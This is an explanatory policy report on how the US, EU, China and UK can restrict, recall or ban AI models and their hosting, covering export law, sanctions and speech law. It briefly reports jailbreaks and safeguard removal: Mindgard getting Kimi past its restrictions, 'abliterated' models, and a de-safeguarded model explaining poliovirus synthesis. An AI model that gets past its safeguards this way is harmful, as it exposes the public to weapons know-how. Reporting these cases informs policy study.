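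The deemed-export rule is about people inside the United States, so for a user abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, even though only the text of the answer had crossed the border. Moving a copy of the weights to a cloud provider's foreign data centre would look much more like an ordinary export.

#### Answers

Export law defines technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this could cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building export-controlled hacking equipment. This theory avoids the problem of whether anything has been released, since the user plainly receives the answer.

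It would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than one on the whole model. Most of what Fable produces has nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick's letter named the two models but listed no such items. To justify controlling the whole model, the government would have to argue that Fable's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which is again the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak.

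#### Other laws

The Remote Access Security Act also weakens Commerce's case. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed the bill in January because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of software over the internet. Commerce also had no ready-made category for model weights, because the administration had announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained one.

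Sanctions law is another possible basis for such an order. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the underlying statute protects the exchange of "informational materials". Legion argued in its complaint that this protection applied to Fable. Export law has a related exclusion for published material, which matters much more for open-weight models.

Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible at first sight, while the Harvard essay called its basis novel and uncertain. But both treat the weights as a natural subject of export control and question whether using a model remotely is an export. The access ban, which forced the worldwide shutdown, was the weakest part of the order.

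### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. The White House's cyber and science offices had requested this, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios's source said that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to Mythos's and that the administration wanted to be sure of the model's safeguards.

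OpenAI confirmed the government's request when it began the preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was starting "at their request" with a small group of partners and had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In this account, OpenAI did not mention a licence requirement like the one in Lutnick's letter, and it presented the step as its own choice.

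The government's influence over the list of customers is less clear. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance, but that in practice OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly two days later. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the release a green light, but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted."

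OpenAI appears to have agreed to the limited release at the government's request, but it is unclear whether it felt free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, to withdraw its best models. Lutnick also reportedly told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's withdrawal, so fear of a similar order can't be the only explanation.

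### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Both OpenAI and the White House referred to the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for the strongest ones, which it calls "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

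Under the voluntary process, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Slaughter and May say an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which the administration shortened after industry objections. The order also allows the developer and the government to choose the trusted partners together, although Quartz (2026) described the GPT-5.6 customer list as going beyond the voluntary framework. OpenAI followed a version of the process before the agencies had written its rules.

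The White House official relied on section 3(c) to argue that releases need no permission, but that section says only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not remove licensing powers that an agency has under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' legal authority. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to get a licence under export law without contradicting the order. Section 5 also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government to enforce section 3(c).

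The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary review, that the criteria may cover too few models and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Critics of the administration worry more about pressure on developers who do take part. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create a "backdoor licensing regime". If refusing a voluntary review can lead to an export order, developers have no published criteria for when it will.

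### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

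Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, while recalling it also covers systems that customers already have. A recall can mean returning the system, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer of a hosted model such as Fable could do both by closing access, but a recall could not reach copies of an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

The procedure addresses several of Anthropic's complaints about the June letter. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself, through an API or with access to the source code. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. It must normally give the developer its grounds for a measure and at least ten working days to respond, although it can move faster in an emergency. EU courts can review its decisions. Anthropic,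 by contrast, had no chance to respond to Lutnick's letter before it took effect, and the letter gave no details of the danger.

The Act is less precise about when a recall is justified. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models) only if there is a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on recall lacks this condition and is subject only to the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would have to rely on the courts to decide how much evidence that takes.

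An EU measure would also be easier for a developer to follow without a worldwide shutdown. It applies to the EU market, so a developer would need to know its customers' locations but not their nationalities. Developers already block services by country. Some users would get around the block by connecting through another country, but the developer could still comply.

### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Six of the AI entries would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The controls would restrict model weights but leave most hosted access alone. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state media report, says the purpose is to protect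 national security and prevent core technologies from leaving the country.

Under the draft, the core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that these tests are alternatives, and that core technology includes weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would qualify on size alone. The ranking test is harder to apply because a developer can't know a model's rank before release, and the rank changes whenever a competitor publishes a better model.

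Other entries depend on the training data or the intended use. China would prohibit exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in its law. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would generally need a licence. One exception applies when such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions.

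China's commerce ministry has said that its proposed AI export controls would not cover certain services offered through APIs, websites and apps, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Weights that are already public would also be exempt, according to an analysis Shivam quotes. A ministry spokesperson promised that open-source releases needing a licence would be cleared as soon as the developer files. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice and warned that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud providers.

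The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and on 1 December the Korean law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the final scope was still to be determined. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including transfers already under way.

| Measure | What it restricts | Test for using it | Position in early December 2026 |
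|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Anthropic | All foreign access to two named models | No published criteria | Lifted on 30 June |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing by force; early release is by agreement | Classified threshold for hacking ability | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model on the EU market | "Necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| China's draft catalogue | Weights and other core technology | Computation, size or ranking; training data; sensitive uses | Draft, with registration in force |

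The American and Chinese approaches would have opposite effects on the same model. The Chinese draft would not have affected Fable's customers, because they used it through an API or an app, but a foreign company would have needed a licence to get the weights. The June letter, if applied to Moonshot AI, would have closed its API to foreign customers, even though the company could offer them the same model as a download.

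Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory. The registration rules cover licences that let people abroad use Chinese technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. A free worldwide download may also count, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the range of activities that exporters must register as unsettled. Even if Moonshot had to register, that duty alone would not have let the ministry refuse the release. The ministry would gain that power only when the licensing rules take effect.

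## Proposals to ban or penalise hosting of particular models

China's draft would let Beijing stop weights from leaving the country. US officials worry instead about Chinese weights coming in, which many American companies already download. Washington can't order Moonshot AI to take back Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can act against American companies that host, buy or use it. Officials and members of Congress have proposed ways to do this since early 2025. By early December 2026, the only bans in force covered the federal government's own systems and suppliers, and DeepSeek was the only developer they named.

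### Who would have to obey

A ban on hosting is the most direct measure, but governments have several milder or narrower options, which differ in whom they apply to and in the consequences for breaking them.

| Measure | Who must obey | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hosting | Model hubs and cloud providers | Whatever the law or order sets, probably fines | Press reports of discussions |
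| Ban on importing Chinese AI | Anyone in the United States | Up to 20 years in prison under Senator Hawley's bill | Bill, not passed |
| Liability for hosts | Model hubs and cloud providers | Damages, and the cost of meeting security requirements | Press reports of a possible executive order |
| Blacklisting the developer | Companies that trade with it | Fines and prison under export or sanctions law | Zhipu listed; threats against others |
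| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Removal of the product, loss of business | Orders in force against DeepSeek |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies that use the model | Undecided; bad publicity does most of the work | Press reports of a plan |
| Ban on models built for one crime | Anyone who makes, keeps or supplies one | Up to five years in prison in the UK | UK legislation |

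Blacklisting a developer may do little to restrict access to its open-weight models. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to it, but downloading Zhipu's weights is an import. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model, whose weights are public, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

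Treasury sanctions would go further, because they generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. They would presumably end paid use of a developer's API and stop American clouds from signing the hosting agreement that Moonshot requires for K3.1 Pro. They may not stop people from running a free copy, partly because sanctions law protects "informational materials".

### Senator Hawley's bill

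Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. The bill would have prohibited imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Violators would have faced the criminal penalties in export law, which allows fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

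The bill targeted importers instead of hosts, which made it both too broad and too narrow for controlling access to a model. On a literal reading, a student who downloaded R1 from a Chinese server would have committed a crime. But someone who downloads a Chinese model from an American host such as Hugging Face, on a server in Virginia, may not be importing anything. The importer would then be whoever uploaded the file, probably the Chinese developer, which US prosecutors can't easily reach.

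Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The bill has mainly served as a precedent for the proposals that followed Kimi K3.

### Options after Kimi K3

White House officials said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also suggested on 22 July that the company had evaded controls on Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

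By then, the administration had been considering restrictions for about a year. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises an Axios report that the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House had explored three options since 2025: a sanctions list for Chinese laboratories, public security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. Commerce reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. K3 and a change of personnel at the White House strengthened those who favoured restrictions.

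The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and the administration has not published a draft, so outsiders cannot say which models, hosts or harms a ban or liability rule would cover.

#### How liability would work on a host

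Liability leaves the decision to the host, which compares what it earns from a model with what it might lose. Ignoring reputation, the host's expected yearly gain from offering the model is

gain = r − c − p × min(L, A),

where r is what it earns from the model after running costs, c the cost of meeting the security requirements, p the yearly chance of losing a lawsuit over the model, L the damages and A everything the host owns. The last term uses the smaller of L and A because a company can't pay more than it has.

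In a hypothetical case, two hosts each earn $1 million a year from K3.1 Pro and face a 2% chance of a $100 million judgment. A large cloud provider's expected loss is $2 million, so it drops the model. A small host with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it keeps hosting the model. Liability would therefore tend to lead the companies with the best security teams to drop the model first.

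Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the administration could create enough regulatory risk to make regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, according to The Decoder. He warned against also scaring off the largest cloud companies, because startups would then move to "sketchier providers".

Security requirements would affect the two hosts more equally. If compliance cost each of them $900,000 a year, the small host would lose money on the model too. A regulator concerned about the risk from small hosts would therefore do better to set requirements in advance and inspect hosts than to rely on lawsuits, though this would work only for hosts within its jurisdiction.

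#### Pressure without a ban

A source close to the government told Axios that a direct ban wasn't needed, and that procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns against American users would work more slowly but last longer. Events so far have fit this account well. In November, Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

The closest they had come was on 19 October, when the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and four related entities. The firm's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him in January of stealing AI trade secrets, and a court partly overturned the conviction in August. The case concerned secrets taken by an employee, not distillation or open weights.

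### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its order against DeepSeek on the same day as those sanctions. Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed it months earlier, on 24 July according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* and several other accounts, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchases and systems.

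An order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already have, along with third-party products developed using "DeepSeek implementations". Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the War Department and the Director of National Intelligence also issued orders against DeepSeek, and that the civilian order is broader because it covers these third-party products.

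The order binds private companies only if they are contractors or subcontractors to federal agencies. The underlying regulation, as published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), does not require removal by any other non-federal entity. An American bank can therefore keep using DeepSeek for its own business.

According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Wiley, a civilian contractor whose contract contains the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used any while doing the work. The inquiry extends to subcontractors. The contractor must report anything it finds within three business days.

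If a software firm builds a website for a civilian agency and writes the code with an AI assistant based on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, the firm has used a covered product during the contract, even if no part of the model reaches the government. The firm may not know this, since the assistant's maker can rename the model and doesn't have to disclose its origin. It is harder still to tell whether distilled models are covered. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 may have started as another company's model, and the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" doesn't specify how much of DeepSeek has to remain.

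ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exemption, a waiver or more time. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. The department must review the order every year.

#### The reasons and the scope

Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. DHS also cited research that found serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

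These are good reasons to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's own app and website, but much weaker reasons to ban a copy of the weights that an agency runs on its own servers, because that copy need not send anything to China. The order makes no exception for local copies. A better argument for covering them is that a model may carry hidden flaws from its training. The two House committees concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

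That argument applies equally to other Chinese developers, but the order names only DeepSeek. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai), of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported the same month that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. The order would not stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen.

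China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the measure, saying it disregarded what the two presidents had agreed. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* reports that the ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests and asked the United States to use the two governments' new AI dialogue instead.

### Naming the companies that use Chinese models

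Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published their joint report on 20 November after seven months of investigating why American companies choose Chinese models. They examined Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer support, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, whose Cursor coding tool includes Composer 2, a model Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

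The chairmen compared these models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers, mostly small and rural, bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is right about how cheap technology spreads but overstates how hard removal would be, since by the chairmen's own account replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the telecoms equipment took years. Their claim that derivatives are harder to trace than hardware is more convincing.

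They urged Congress and the administration to go well beyond the DeepSeek order. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main proposals: a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models a product contains. None of these proposals is law, and the report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairs and any bill will need new lead sponsors.

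The Trump administration has discussed a milder step. In a November Reuters report, three people said that the Treasury and the White House science office had considered making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). The aim was to discourage use without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill, advanced in September, that takes a similar approach by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

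A disclosure rule would need to define what counts as using a model. Airbnb knowingly chose Qwen. A company whose programmers work in Cursor has used a derivative of Kimi, perhaps without knowing, and so in a sense have the customers who run the resulting code. If the rule covered only companies that choose a model themselves, a firm could avoid it by buying a finished product from a supplier. If it covered everyone further along the supply chain, companies would need something like the AI bill of materials to comply.

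Publicity already seems to have some effect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", although no rule requires it to. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, makes the competing Grok models, so Cursor had another reason to switch. Demand elsewhere has held up. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, the three most used models in October were all Chinese.

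### The case for going after hosts

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has made the best argument that a ban could work. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says the government should test open and closed models alike, whatever country they come from, and ban those that fail. His target differs from Hawley's, and he calls a ban on open models as such "a terrible idea".

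MacCarthy argues that a ban on published weights is possible, although many people think otherwise because copies spread around the world within minutes. Someone who wants a dangerous model must still get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The model would survive underground, but most companies and ordinary users would no longer want it. Governments ban guns, pirated films and images of child abuse knowing that some people will get them anyway.

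MacCarthy is mostly right about who can run the largest models, since K3.1 Pro needs hardware that few people own. He goes too far in implying that users have no other way to use a model, because torrents bypass the hubs and small models run on a laptop. He acknowledges that hosts outside the United States are a further gap, and proposes cooperating with China on a narrow list of shared dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He thinks Washington would have more influence in those talks if it made safety testing a condition of selling any model in the American market.

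How well a ban on hosts works depends heavily on whom it is meant to stop. It works well if the worry is that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese technology or install a model with hidden flaws. Those users are companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which have lawyers and reputations to protect and would almost certainly stop using the models.

A hosting ban is much less suited to stopping criminals. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have hindered that attacker only if the model ran on an American host. The chairmen also say that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, which a serious criminal group can afford.

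A third purpose is to punish distillation. A hosting ban would cut any income that a developer such as Moonshot earns from agreements with large American hosts. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away on more generous terms.

### "Conduct, not code"

Two letters in July opposed a ban. The Little Tech Association, a startup group, sent the first on 22 July with 179 signatories, including the startup investor Y Combinator. It argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access to every model. The association cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered founders in the signatories' own network and counted American open models as well as Chinese ones, so the figure is roughly an upper limit on the share of those founders a ban on Chinese models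 would affect.

More than 70 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the second letter, dated 24 July. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but said that prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that open models let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that he doubted open weights made safeguards easier to develop, and wrote, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* supports his view, reporting that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 past its restrictions, after which the model produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Anthropic can ban a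 customer who does this with Claude, but Moonshot can't see it happen on someone else's computer. This is a good argument about oversight, but it doesn't show what a hosting ban would add, since people who misuse a model this way can use a copy they already have.

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave opponents of a ban their slogan, which is to regulate "conduct, not code". He asked how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. No published proposal answers these questions. He also pointed out that officials' calls to ban strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 did not lead to bans.

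His alternatives are to prosecute the use of fraudulent accounts, which Chinese developers allegedly used to collect outputs, enforce trade secret law, limit prohibited companies' access to chips and computing, and let the government refuse to buy products it distrusts. Washington has since done two of these things, through the DeepSeek order and November's rule on rented chips.

The slogan is most convincing about distillation, where the wrong is in how a developer got the outputs. Even there, prosecutors can't arrest people in China, so officials keep returning to measures against American hosts. The slogan is a weaker answer to MacCarthy, because if a model would help almost anyone make a biological weapon, acting only on conduct means waiting for an attack. The two sides disagree about whether any published model is that dangerous and whether a ban would keep it from the few people who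 would misuse it.

### Who would gain

Nearly everyone in the debate has money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds, and startups want cheaper AI. According to The Decoder, many of the letter's backers would also like to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

A ban would help companies that sell closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI face cheap Chinese competition as they prepare to go public. OpenAI signed the July letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. A ban would help Google sell Gemini but hurt its cloud business. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who has no such product to protect, opposed new rules, arguing that light regulation was working.

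Each side's financial interest in the outcome is a reason to check its factual claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true. Anthropic would profit from a ban, but it may be right that Chinese laboratories copied its models. Microsoft would lose revenue, but it may be right that a ban would fail.

### Models built for one crime

A ban can avoid most of this dispute if it covers only models that have no lawful purpose. The UK government took this approach in February 2025 with a new offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers "CSA image-generators", the bill's term for programs or files made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply one faces up to five years in prison.

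Whether a model is legal depends on its purpose. A general image generator that a criminal could misuse is legal, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images is illegal, as is the small add-on file that converts the general model into that version. The model's size and country of origin are irrelevant. Police can prove purpose from the training images, the file name or the way the maker advertised the model.

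Unlike a hosting ban, this law also covers models that people run at home, which cloud providers may never see, because possession is an offence wherever the file is. A hub that knowingly offered such a model for download could be committing the offence of supplying it. Police would still mostly find these files as they find illegal images, by searching the devices of people they already suspect.

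Developers risked breaking the law if they tested whether their own models could produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests.

The bill appears to have passed Parliament in spring 2026 and become the Crime and Policing Act. New offences in Britain often take effect only on a date that ministers set later, so anyone relying on this one would need to check the Act's commencement regulations.

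This approach would be hard to extend to hacking or weapons. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. But security researchers also use models that don't refuse, and a model altered to answer everything has no single purpose that a court could identify. A purpose test would be even harder to apply to Mindgard's experiment, because the researchers used unaltered Kimi weights that any business could have downloaded.

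## US law on forbidding hosts to carry published weights

A US order forbidding hosts to carry Kimi K3.1 Pro would affect many businesses that use the model lawfully, so the government would need a firm legal basis. Presidents often use export control and sanctions law against foreign technology, but both have exclusions that favour publicly available information. These exclusions gave Anthropic little protection in June, because it had never published Fable's weights. However, they are a serious obstacle to restricting an open-weight model.

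### The export exclusion for published material

US export rules cover technology and software located in the United States, even if a foreign company made them. Without an exclusion, a copy of K3.1 Pro on a server in Virginia would fall under the rules whenever someone in Brazil downloaded it. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software once it is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough.

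Moonshot AI's licence requires large hosting firms to sign a separate agreement. That condition limits who may sell the model as a service, not who may pass on the file, so any argument by Commerce that it is a restriction looks weak. A developer that gives its weights only to people it approves would have more trouble claiming the exclusion for published material.

The exclusion is only a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it without Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had one exception, for some encryption software. In 2020 Commerce added a second, for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. These files stay under export control even when they are free on the internet. A third exception could cover the weights of certain models.

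Export rules would do little about K3.1 Pro because they restrict only what leaves the country or reaches foreign persons, so an American host could go on serving Americans. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the rules, also requires the government to consider certain factors before it controls an emerging technology. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) lists three: how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. The case for controlling a Chinese model that anyone can download is weak on all three.

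Commerce would have a stronger case before a release, while the weights are still unpublished. For example, it could have tried to require a licence before Meta posted the weights of Muse Spark Open. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

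The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings in foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Officials suggested declaring one over Chinese models in summer 2026, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, limits this power. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* bars the president from regulating imports or exports of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Its examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs, and the protection applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The exceptions for some export-controlled items and for acts that espionage law forbids apply only to exports, and an American company that downloads K3.1 Pro from China is importing it.

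Two federal courts applied the amendment to hosts in 2020. Under President Trump's use of IEEPA against ByteDance's video app TikTok, the Commerce Department had told app stores to stop offering the app and hosting companies to stop carrying its traffic. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. A month later, in a case brought by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the wider restrictions, including those on hosting. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, but both judges found that the videos were probably informational materials and that the government was restricting them indirectly. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021.

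Weights are a harder case than videos. The statute's list of informational materials is open-ended, and a finished file that people copy freely has much in common with a CD-ROM. But people use weights to make a computer do something, not to read or watch, and a court could decide that Congress meant to protect only works like books and films. Harvard Law Review describes Fable and its outputs as "arguably" informational materials, but the lawsuit that raised the point ended without a ruling.

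Treasury also limits the protection to material that already exists. Buying a finished film from a sanctioned studio is generally allowed, but commissioning a new one isn't. If courts treated weights like films, sanctions on Moonshot AI could stop an American company from paying it to customise a model but not from downloading K3.1 Pro.

Some officials may prefer to use Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on foreign information technology. Harvard Law Review found it a poor fit for Fable because it targets imports, but that focus makes it a better fit for Chinese weights. The order rests on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment limits it too. Commerce used the order in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and Kaspersky left the market without obtaining a ruling on the amendment.

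Just Security suggests that a company whose technology has been stolen through distillation could also ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of the infringing product. This probably won't work for weights that arrive over the internet, because a federal appeals court held in ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles and not digital files sent electronically.

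### Whether weights are speech

Congress could override both exclusions with a new statute, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. The court cases closest to the question of weights date from the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish its source code or his paper about it without a licence. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing system restrained this speech in advance, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural protections.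 The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that panel ruled. The opinion therefore binds no court, although many judges have cited it.

A ban on hosting weights could survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights were speech. In a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his course, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order that stopped a website from posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea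 it expressed.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights don't qualify as speech. An engineer can read a program's source code, but nobody can learn much from a list of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but if that made it speech, everything would be speech.

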